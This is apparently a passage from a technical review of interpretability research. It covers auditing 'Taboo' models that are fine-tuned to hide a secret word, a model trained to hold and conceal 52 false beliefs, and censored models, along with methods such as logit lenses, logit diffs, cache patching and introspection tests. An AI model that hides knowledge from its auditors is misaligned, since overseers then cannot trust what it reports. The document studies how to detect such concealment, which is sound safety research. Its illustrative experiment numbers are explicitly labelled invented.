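| Feature tokens | 84.7 | 35.0 | 57.6 |

When the auditor was given the same readouts from the original Gemma, its success rate on the secret word fell to between 9% and 30%, so the useful information came from fine-tuning.

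No readout was best for all three secrets. The logit lens made guesses about the encoded instruction worse, while embedding similarity doubled the score. This makes sense because the researchers read the positions of the encoded text itself, where the meaning of the current token matters, and the logit lens decodes predictions of the next token. Cywiński and colleagues write that tokens were more useful than feature descriptions for all three secrets. But in their table, descriptions reached 85.4% for gender, while the best token method reached 68.2%. A description can name a broad concept like gender directly, whereas the token lists mixed words for both genders.

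The results changed when the prompts asked directly for the secret. The auditor found the secret word 1.1% of the time with no readout and 4.1% with the logit lens. According to the paper's abstract, activation readouts are the most effective techniques for the remaining setting, which can only mean the Taboo models, but one prompting method did better on these prompts, at 7.2%. Readouts helped with the user's gender about as much as they did on ordinary requests, and helped more with the encoded instruction, where embedding similarity raised the score from 13.4 to 52.2.

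Cywiński and colleagues explain the collapse by noting that a model can refuse a direct question without using the word, so in most of these cases it may not represent the word at all. If so, a word that a model has learned to avoid isn't always present in its activations, but appears when the model needs it to give a hint.

But the scores alone don't establish this. The auditor saw 100 lens tokens at once. When the answer hinted at a shiny metal, the auditor could pick "gold" from the list, but a refusal gave it no such clue. In one published refusal, "gold" was the top lens token, but the researchers picked that example for clarity, so it doesn't show how often this happens. The word's rank in each list would show whether the representation had disappeared or the auditor had failed to recognise it.

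*Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) looked for the secret words in 21 of the Taboo models without using an auditor. It compared each model's activations with those of the original Gemma on the same transcripts, again at layer 32 and at the tokens that open each assistant turn. It divided the activations into regions and kept those that contained activations from the fine-tuned model and none from the original. In 17 of the 21 models, the secret word was among the four tokens closest to the centre of at least one such region, and in 12 it was the closest. The comparison accounts for hints in earlier turns, which could affect later readings, because the original model had read the same hints.

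None of these readouts tests whether the representation at layer 32 affects the hints. The training did affect the models' behaviour. When asked in the October study to think of any word and give a hint for it, they tended to describe their secret word, about as clearly as the original model did when the prompt supplied the word. Ablating the word's direction at layer 32 would test whether those hints depend on that direction.

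### Related words in the output logits

The final logits also contain traces of the secret, even where the word itself has become unlikely. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits of a fine-tuned model with those of the original on ordinary web text. For token $v$ after text $x$, the difference is

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{original}}(x)$$

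The method lists the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, then counts how often each token makes the list. The recommended settings are 1,000 documents, the first 30 positions of each document and the top 100 tokens per position. With a vocabulary of 200,000, a randomly chosen token would make the list at 0.05% of positions.

For the Taboo model whose word is "smile", "photographers" and "selfies" each appeared on the list at 51.8% of positions, "emojis" at 42.7% and "photographs" at 40.7%. "Smile" itself was not among the 20 most frequent tokens. Kocher and colleagues attribute this to training that actively suppresses the word but not the words associated with it.

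This fits the gradient shown earlier. Training lowers a token's probability wherever the model was likely to write it, and "selfies" was presumably a less common candidate than "smile". It also fits the October study, in which the "gold" model revealed its word far more readily in other languages than in English. Cywiński and colleagues hypothesise that training had strongly suppressed the English token but not its translations. In one of their lens readings, Turkish, Portuguese and Chinese words for gold appeared alongside the English one.

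The absence of "smile" from the list is weaker evidence than it looks, because the method counts only the largest increases. The logit of "smile" may have fallen, stayed the same or risen less than the logit of "selfies". A list of the tokens whose logits fell most would test the suppression directly. The published Taboo result also covers only one word.

A token can rise often and still be unlikely. The differences show what training changed, even on text where the model would almost never write any of these words.

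The same list contains many tokens that join a long dash to a word, such as "—you" and "—it". The published training conversations for "gold" are full of long dashes, so the method probably picks up the writing style of the model that generated the training text. An investigator who didn't know the secret would have to decide to ignore the dashes and focus on the photographs.

### An unusually strong signal

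Photography words rose at about half the positions in web text that had nothing to do with the game. An ordinary model's preference for "Paris" is much narrower, since it is strong after "The capital of France is" and negligible in most other sentences. Methods that work on Taboo models could therefore fail on an ordinary model with an output filter.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) raises this objection to model organisms in general. The paper examines 33 fine-tuned models, including Taboo models, and finds traces of the training subject in the average difference between the activations of the fine-tuned and original models, even on unrelated text. If every training example concerns one subject, the model can lower its loss by shifting its activations towards that subject all the time. Ordinary training covers a mixture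 of subjects, so it would penalise such a constant shift.

Two studies from 2026 used natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation vector in words and another reconstructs the vector from the description. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, the descriptions for one group of Taboo models named the secret word at 21% of the positions in the user's message and 15% of those in the reply, so the word is readable while the model is still processing the question. The descriptions named a different Taboo model's secret at no more than 1.9% of positions, so guessing common secret words can't fully explain these rates.

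*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) searched for words about the game, such as "secret word" and "hint". It found such words for every Taboo model based on Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B, mainly near the start of the prompt. In the models based on Gemma 3 12B, only one position gave any signal. Training had left a trace of the whole task, which may partly explain the strength of the secret word readings.

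The size of this advantage depends on the readout. Suppose an answer has 40 tokens and the lens gives a Taboo word a probability of 0.05 at every one, for an average of 0.05. In an ordinary model, the lens might give "Paris" 0.80 at the one position where the model was about to write it and nothing elsewhere, for an average of 0.02. A common token with 0.03 throughout would rank above "Paris", so averaging would miss a preference that is obvious at the right position.

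Mixing other text into the training data can weaken a constant shift. Cywiński and colleagues did this for the three later Taboo models, adding ten turns of unrelated chat for every turn about the secret. Readouts still doubled the auditor's success when the user asked for a hint, so the signal doesn't depend entirely on training only on the game. Their weak results on direct questions suggest that the added chat may have made the signal more dependent on context, although the earlier and later models also differ in other ways.

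Kocher and colleagues tested dilution more systematically, on a small Qwen model trained to believe false claims about baking, such as that cakes need frozen butter. They mixed the baking text with up to twice as much ordinary text. At every ratio, comparing logits recovered more relevant tokens than comparing activations did. But the model was not trained to avoid words about cake, so the test shows how well a subject can be detected after dilution and doesn't cover suppressed words.

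Kocher and colleagues also examined a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about AI systems and then to hide them. The raised tokens included "Kotlin" and "chocolate", which match particular beliefs. They link such tokens to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. Some matches are loose, such as "math" for a belief about reassuring users that mathematics is difficult, and with 52 beliefs to choose from, some would arise by chance.

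### Suppression that nobody built for an experiment

Tests on models with ordinary commercial suppression are closer to practical use but harder to score. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests steering, deception probes and other methods on Chinese models whose developers restricted what the models say about certain subjects. This censorship covers whole subjects, so there is usually no single word whose rank a researcher could look up. A deception probe can at best indicate that an answer is untruthful, not which words the model would otherwise have written.

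Diff Mining accidentally found a hint that ordinary assistant training suppresses some words. When Kocher and colleagues mixed more web text into the baking model's training data, the tokens that became more likely often included pornographic and vulgar words. They suggest that the model's earlier assistant training may have suppressed these words and that the web text partly restored them. They also offer a simpler explanation, that web text contains many such words and training on it makes them more likely. Running the same training on a version of the model from before its assistant training would help tell which is right, because only the first explanation predicts a larger rise in the assistant.

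An output filter allows a cleaner test than either of these cases. It needs no fine-tuning, so it adds no extra signal to the model, and the unfiltered logits show which word was blocked and the exact position where the model ranked it first.

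## What remains after a different word has been forced

Suppose a filter removes " Paris" after "The capital of France is", and the program writes " a" instead. The network's preference for " Paris" was intact when the filter acted, but the network now has to continue "The capital of France is a". Whether any of that preference can remain depends on what the network receives at this next step.

### The block itself leaves no trace

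1. To process " a", the network uses its weights, the token itself, its position, and the cached keys and values of the earlier tokens.
2. The network computed those keys and values before the filter acted, so the filter can't have changed them.
3. The program passes on the token that it chose, but no record of how it chose it.
4. The activations at " a" are therefore the same whether a filter forced the token or the model sampled it freely.

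The argument then repeats for every later token, as long as the text stays the same. The activation at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ is a function of the tokens so far,

$$h_{\ell,t} = F_\ell(x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

and the filter doesn't appear in it. In the four-token example at the start, " a" had an unfiltered probability of 0.041, so about one unfiltered run in 24 would write it by chance. Apart from rounding, that run's later activations would match those of the filtered run for as long as the two texts agree.

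A filter changes which text a model produces, so the activations on filtered answers will differ from those on ordinary answers. Feeding the filtered answers to the same model with the filter off would reproduce the same activations. A model might also infer from the text that something is odd, for instance after three paragraphs without the letter A, but it could infer the same from three such paragraphs by a human author.

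Experiments on what remains after a forced word don't need a filter. The researcher can write the substitute into the model's answer and let the model continue, which is called prefilling. But comparing a blocked run with an unblocked one on identical text will always show zero difference, so researchers have to compare cases that differ in how strongly the model preferred the blocked word beforehand.

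### Stored preference and renewed inference

A reading of "Paris" at a later position can have two sources. The cached keys and values at "is" may hold part of the earlier preference for "Paris". The model can also infer "Paris" again from "capital" and "France", which are still in the text.

The two sources are hard to tell apart because they nearly always occur together. A context that made the model prefer "Paris" usually still implies "Paris" three words later. There are also intermediate cases. The model may have worked out "Paris" as early as the word "France" and stored the result there. If it uses that result later, it is neither recalling what it was about to write at "is" nor inferring "Paris" again from the words alone.

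One way to separate the sources is to compare two prompts that can share a continuation:

- "The capital of France is"
- "The flag of France is"

Both prompts can continue with " a source of pride for many people", but only the first makes "Paris" a likely next word. Both mention France, so a general association between France and Paris can't explain a difference between them. The substitute " a" is also better than " Lyon", which would make the statement false, so that a later reading of "Paris" might be a reaction to the error.

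The experiment then has four steps:

1. Record the blocked mass at "is" for both prompts, and the injected surprisal of " a". With the earlier numbers these are 0.83 and 4.3 bits for the capital. For the flag, the blocked mass might be 0.001.
2. Feed the model both prompts with the same continuation.
3. At each token of the continuation, record the rank of "Paris" in a lens and its score on a probe, along with those of other capitals as a baseline.
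4. Replace the cached keys and values from before the substitute and take the readings again.

For the third step, the ranks of "Paris" in the Jacobian lens at one middle layer might look like this (all the numbers for this experiment are invented):

| Token read | After the capital prompt | After the flag prompt |
|---|---|---|
| " a" | 6 | 310 |
| " source" | 25 | 420 |
| " of" | 90 | 380 |
| " pride" | 40 | 350 |

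"Paris" stays much easier to read after the capital prompt than after the other one. The table doesn't show why, because the two prompts differ both in what the model was about to write and in what the text still implies.

### Patching the cache

In the fourth step, the researcher addresses this by stopping the capital run just before " a" and replacing the keys and values at "is", in every layer, with those from the flag run. The words "capital of France" keep their own keys and values. The model then processes the continuation from its first token. Starting later would leave keys and values from the unpatched run at " a" and " source", and these may already contain a copy of what the patch was meant to remove. The prompts must also have the same number of tokens, because in many models the keys depend on position.

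The opposite patch leaves "is" alone and replaces the three words before it. With both patches and their combination, the probe scores for "Paris" at " pride" might be:

| Cache for "capital of France" | Cache for "is" | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Capital run | Capital run | 3.0 |
| Capital run | Flag run | 2.4 |
| Flag run | Capital run | 0.9 |
| Flag run | Flag run | 0.4 |

The total difference between the prompts is 2.6. Replacing the cache at "is" removes 0.6 of it, or 0.5 if the other words have already been replaced. Replacing the other words removes about 2. In this example, roughly a fifth of the difference depends on what the model stored at "is", and the rest reaches " pride" from the earlier words without passing through "is".

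Even that fifth may not be a preference for the next word, because the patch also replaces the information at "is" that the sentence is about a capital. A narrower patch would change only the component of the residual stream along the "Paris" direction at "is", and let each layer compute its keys and values from the result. At "France", one could replace the cache in the upper layers only. The lower layers would still supply the word, but this would remove anything the model had computed in the upper layers.

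None of these scores shows an effect on the text. To test for one, the researcher can extend the continuation with "Its name is" and measure the probability of "Paris" under all four conditions. The probability may well be high whenever "capital of France" is intact, because the new sentence requires the same inference. In that case, a stored preference would exist but would not be needed to predict "Paris". One pair of prompts would not be enough to settle this, so a proper study would need many countries and several continuations.

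### Do hidden states contain words the model didn't write?

The closest experiments try to predict later text from a hidden state. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used linear approximations and interventions to try to predict tokens two or more positions ahead from a single hidden state of GPT-J-6B. At some layers, their predictions matched the model's own later predictions more than 48% of the time. The state at "France" could therefore already contain some of the information used to predict "Paris", before the model reaches "is".

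However, these are predictions of what the model goes on to write, so they show that a state can contain information about later tokens, but not that it still represents a word after the text has continued differently. Some later tokens are also easy to guess from the current one, so 48% doesn't mean that the model had planned nearly half of its text.

Zur, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *Are language models aware of the road not taken?*, come nearer to the question. They used a costly method called Forking Paths Analysis on solutions written by Llama-3.2 3B Instruct. At each token $t$, the method puts in other likely tokens $w$, samples several completions $x^{(s)}$ for each, and records the final answers $R$. Averaging these, with likelier tokens counting for more, gives the outcome distribution

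$$o_t = \mathbb{E}_{w,s}\left[R\big(x_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\big)\right]$$

A linear probe then predicted $o_t$ from the activation at token $t$. On ten mathematics problems, the best probes had a KL loss of 0.11, compared with 1.53 for always guessing equal probabilities and 0.85 for always guessing the most common answer.

The more informative comparison is with a probe on Gemma-2 2B's activations for the same text. It reached 0.19, so most of the prediction is possible from the text alone. The remaining advantage of the Llama probe suggests that Llama's activations contain something specific to Llama, but Gemma is also the smaller model and may simply represent the problems less well. The held-out tokens seem to come from the same solutions as the training tokens, which makes the task easier for both probes because $o_t$ often barely changes from one token to the next.

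The tokens that matter for a blocked word are the few where the solution could have gone either way. Suppose "loss" has a probability of 0.6 and leads to answer B 5% of the time, while "profit" has a probability of 0.4 and leads to B 90% of the time. Before the model chooses, the probability of B is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.90 = 0.39. Once the model has written "loss", it falls to 0.05. If the activation at "loss" still predicted 0.39, it would contain information about the path the model didn't take. An average over all tokens can't show this, because such tokens are rare.

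In one of the solutions, the model reached such a fork at token 114, where it wrote "loss" although the correct answer was a 3% profit. Zur and colleagues had built a steering vector for the correct answer and tried it at every token. It often worked before the fork, but its success fell abruptly to almost zero afterwards. Across the tokens of this solution, steering success had a correlation of 0.57 with the correct answer's existing probability, on logarithmic scales.

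The sudden drop counts against the idea that the rejected path stays available enough for a small push to restore it. The correct answer could still have been in the activations, though. Once "loss" was written, it made the correct answer less likely at every later step, and the vector may have been too weak to overcome that.

In *From Candidate Tokens to Final Outcomes*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) appended each plausible next token to the same unfinished solution, sampled 128 completions, and tested whether a probe could identify which candidate led to more correct answers. The best probe ordered pairs of candidates with an AUC of 58.7%, compared with 50% for guessing and 50.9% for the model's own token probabilities. The signal is weak, and they selected this probe from many combinations of layer and size. Letting a similar probe choose tokens during generation did raise accuracy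 by 4.3 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.6 to 8.3. The more important limitation is that they read each activation after adding the candidate to the text, so the result shows how a token affects the network once it is present, not whether the network represents a candidate that was never added.

### Asking a model whether it meant the word

Researchers can also ask a model about a word it was forced to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey shows a Claude model a sentence and asks which word comes to mind. Lindsey fills in the model's answer with a random word, such as "bread", then asks whether the model meant to say it or it was an accident. Models usually answer, correctly, that it was an accident.

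To do this, a model has to estimate how likely it was to give that answer. As with "Paris", it could work this out again from the sentence or use what it had computed before the answer. To distinguish these two routes, Lindsey added the concept vector for "bread" to the activations at the tokens of the sentence, before the forced word. The text stayed the same, so a model that relied only on the text should still have called the answer an accident.

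Across 50 sentence-word pairs, Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the forced word significantly less often when Lindsey added the matching vector within a certain range of layers. It also invented reasons why the word had come to mind. The effect peaked slightly past the middle of the network. Adding the vector two thirds of the way up, at the layer that had worked best in Lindsey's other introspection tests, had no such effect.

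Two controls make the result more convincing. Adding the vector only after the forced word, when the model was asked whether that word was an accident, didn't have a similar effect. So activating "bread" at any point is not enough, and the vector has to be present before the forced word. The other control added the vector of a random different word, to check that the disturbance alone wasn't responsible.

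That second control matters because steering might make a model accept a forced word just by pushing it towards "yes" in general. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes a finding by Godet that steering pushes Mistral-22B towards "yes" on questions it would normally answer with "no", including whether 1 + 1 = 3. If such a push explained why models accept forced words, a random vector should work as well as the matching one. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reports that open models could detect that something was unusual without reliably identifying it, which raises a related doubt about Lindsey's separate test of whether models notice an injected concept. Such detection couldn't produce Lindsey's prefill result on its own, because that result depends on a match between the concept and the forced word.

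The experiment is good evidence that activations from before a forced word can affect what a model later writes about it, but weaker evidence that they do so as an intention. Because "bread" was added to the activations at every token of the sentence, the model may have treated the sentence as being about bread, and then worked out afresh that "bread" was a reasonable answer. Lindsey checked that the model could still copy the sentence word for word, but it could do that and still associate the words with bread.

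Lindsey also tested the opposite case from a blocked word, adding a preference for the word in the text, whereas a filter leaves a preference for a word that isn't there. An experiment closer to the "Paris" question would first leave the activations alone, find the answer the model would have given, and force a different one. One could then remove the original answer's component from the cache and check whether the model still disowns the substitute as often.

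*Latent Introspection* (2026) shows more directly that the cache can carry information that isn't in the text. The researchers added concepts such as cats, bread and music to activations early in a conversation, then switched the steering off before asking about it, so only the cached keys and values could carry the concept forward. When the prompt included a document on how a model might access such information, the model detected the injection in 39.9% of cases and wrongly reported one in 0.8%. An injected concept may be much stronger than an ordinary preference for "Paris", though, so this result doesn't show what the cache usually carries.

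In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues prefilled Claude's answer so that it acted against its preferences. The Jacobian lens showed "BUT", without any artificial vector being added. By the no-trace argument, "BUT" would also appear if the model had sampled the same answer by chance. It presumably reflects a mismatch between the answer and what the model would normally write, but a mismatch doesn't identify what the model would have written instead. A model could represent that "Lyon" is wrong after "The capital of France is" while "Paris" is hard to read from its activations.

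### The lasting effect of the substitute

The forced word stays in the text and can have lasting effects. In *Beyond the Opening*, Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied three reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before answering. The working tends to be long when it begins with "Okay" or "Alright" and short when it begins with "First" or "To", even when the researchers force the opening word.

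One experiment tested whether the effect works only through the text that follows the first token. It replaced the first token of a solution, kept the next 199, and had the model continue from there. The table gives the average number of further tokens on school mathematics problems for solutions that had begun with "Okay" or "Alright".

| Model | Original opening | "To" instead | "First" instead |
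|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1,461 | 419 | 525 |
| Qwen-7B | 1,019 | 483 | 347 |
| Llama-8B | 1,348 | 683 | 666 |

A single word forced 200 tokens earlier cut the remaining length by half or more. Accuracy fell by no more than about three percentage points, so the models had not simply broken down. Replacing a short opening with a long one had the opposite effect. The changes were smaller on programming tasks, where the shorter openings cut the remaining length by 5 to 13%.

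Liu and colleagues then compared the next-word probabilities under the two openings at every position. Most of the difference came from a few positions, with the most sensitive 10% accounting for 69 to 82% of the total. When the researchers stopped the sensitive positions from attending to the first token, the gap in length between outputs beginning with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51 to 96%, depending on the model, the task and the threshold for calling a position sensitive. Blocking every third position reduced the gap less, although it affected more positions. Some of the remaining gap may come from the tokens in between, whose cached activations also depend on the opening.

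Liu and colleagues held the later text fixed and varied something earlier, as the "Paris" experiment does. But they varied a written word, and the model had access to both that word and its cached activations. Their results therefore suggest that any later effect of a ban could come from the replacement word rather than from a remaining preference for the blocked one. If a filter blocks "Okay" and the program writes "First", the solution will probably be shorter because of "First", whether or not any preference for "Okay" remains.

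The same set-up could test for such a remainder by forcing "First" on every question and checking whether the models work longer on questions where "Okay" had been very likely. The comparison would have to match questions by difficulty, because harder questions might make "Okay" more likely and also need more work. The concentration in a few positions also matters for the "Paris" experiment, where reading only the next three or four tokens, or averaging over a whole paragraph, could miss an effect that appears at one later word.

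### Reasoning without the preferred words

Most of the remaining evidence is behavioural. If a model can still reach its goal after a filter has blocked its preferred words, some of the information it needs must have survived. Kamijo and colleagues tested an extreme case by blocking each model's top choice at the start of every word. They then counted how many school mathematics problems each model still solved, out of those it could solve normally.

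| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8% | 48% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 15% | 45% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 25% | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14% | 16% |

Instruction tuning helped a great deal in three families. In the Llama family, only the larger, 70-billion-parameter model showed a clear gain. Among the tuned Qwen models, retention rose from 6% at 0.5 billion parameters to 93% at 32 billion, and was 85% at 72 billion. The tuned models didn't have an easier task. In the three families where tuning helped a great deal, the filter injected more surprisal into the tuned version than into the base version, presumably because the tuned version puts more probability on its first choice.

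Kamijo and colleagues looked at 64 problems that the tuned Llama-3.1-8B solved normally but not under blocking. The model seldom failed because of a single arithmetic mistake. More often, it never reached a final answer or repeated a fragment until it ran out of tokens. In one case it kept splitting 216 into smaller and smaller sums.

How much a filter damages the text depends on where it acts. Mid-word blocking reduced accuracy to between 1% and 5% in all four model families. Blocking the start of words in Python code was about as destructive. Nearly every model failed every programming problem, and one Llama model solved only one of 102. Unlike "because" in an essay, which can be replaced with "since", Python keywords such as "def" and "return" have no synonyms.

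The code result is a reason for caution when inferring representations from behaviour. The filter blocks "return" only where the model ranks it first, so the output failed where the model's preference was clearest. Output can fail under a ban because the text leaves no way to express the preference, even when the model still has it.

Retained accuracy is also hard to interpret. At the mildest setting, the filter removes only the top token, so the model can still write the same word with different capitalisation or in smaller pieces. Kamijo and colleagues acknowledge that their rule for finding word starts can miss numerals, which the model needs most in a mathematics problem. Some of the retained accuracy could therefore come from models that wrote the important tokens freely and only had to rephrase the words around them. Counting how often the model still wrote the blocked word within the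 next few tokens would show how much it actually rerouted.

### Describing a word without the obvious words

The Taboo experiment of Candussio and colleagues covers 194 Italian cards, and each card's list of forbidden words stays fixed for the whole text. The model has up to 30 words to describe the target. With gemma-3-4b-it, filters did slightly better than naming the forbidden words in the prompt. Banning tokens in advance gave 98.5% valid descriptions, and backtracking gave 96.4%.

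Some descriptions written under the filters were invalid, mainly because the models, unable to use the obvious clues, sometimes wrote the target word itself. Neither the prompt nor the filter prohibited this. These leaks were more common with GPT-OSS-20B. With reasoning off, only about 82% of its descriptions were valid under either filter. With reasoning on, 97.4% were valid when the prompt named the forbidden words, and 92.3% and 87.1% were valid under the two filters.

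Banning tokens in advance can also block far more than the words on the card. The forbidden list for the exclamation "accipicchia" includes the phrase "per la miseria". Since the method also bans every token that shares a beginning with "per" or "la", it blocked 2,171 tokens, including common prepositions and articles.

Candussio and colleagues tested whether the descriptions still conveyed the target by having models guess it from them. The next table shows how often the target's first token was among gemma-3-4b-it's top ten guesses for descriptions generated by the same model.

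| Method | Valid descriptions | Target in top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Words named in the prompt | 91.2% | 11.3% |
| Backtracking filter | 96.4% | 17.0% |
| Feature steering | 55.7% | 21.1% |

They suggest that filters push a model towards precise paraphrases, whereas a prompt makes it overcautious. The difference between 11.3% and 17.0% of 194 cards is 11 cards. At most seven of the backtracking filter's descriptions were invalid, so leaked targets could explain only part of the advantage.

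For steering, they propose that the model loses the forbidden words but keeps the associations behind them. The table doesn't support this as it stands. More than 40% of the steered descriptions broke the rules, and the forbidden words on a Taboo card are the best clues to its target, so using them should make the target easier to guess. Comparing only the valid descriptions from each method would be fairer.

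Eight people also guessed from the models' descriptions. They found the target in 38% of cases with filters, 31% with steering and 23% with the prompt. The published percentages fit 24 correct guesses out of 63, 9 out of 29, and 15 out of 64. With so few guesses, the filters' lead over the prompt is a little under two standard errors, and steering differs from each of the others by less than one. Descriptions that leak the target would again help the filters. People guessing from other people's descriptions found the target 85 to 95% of the time.

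### Why a good paraphrase isn't proof

Suppose a filter blocks "Paris" for a whole answer and the model writes "The capital of France is the city on the Seine where the Eiffel Tower stands". It is reasonable to guess that the model had "Paris" in its activations throughout and was describing it. The results from Taboo and the mathematics problems make this more plausible, since the models often kept to the point when they couldn't use their preferred words.

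But the model could produce the sentence in other ways. The question about the capital of France is still in the context, so at each step the model can work out what would fit next without using anything it stored when the word was blocked. It might arrive at "Paris" again each time, or it might go directly from "capital of France" to "Seine", because the two often occur together in its training text. In the Taboo experiment, the target word stays in the prompt, so a model can return to it for new clues without relying on the forbidden words.

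The two explanations predict the same text but different results from patching. A researcher can take the answer up to "The capital of France is the city on the", replace the cached activations from the step where the filter blocked "Paris", and process the later words again. If "Seine" becomes less likely, the model was using something it had stored at that step. If only changes to "capital of France" have that effect, the model was using those earlier words. If "Seine" stays likely after the researcher removes the "Paris" direction at every position, the model probably didn't need that representation of "Paris" to describe the city, though it may hold a second copy in another direction.
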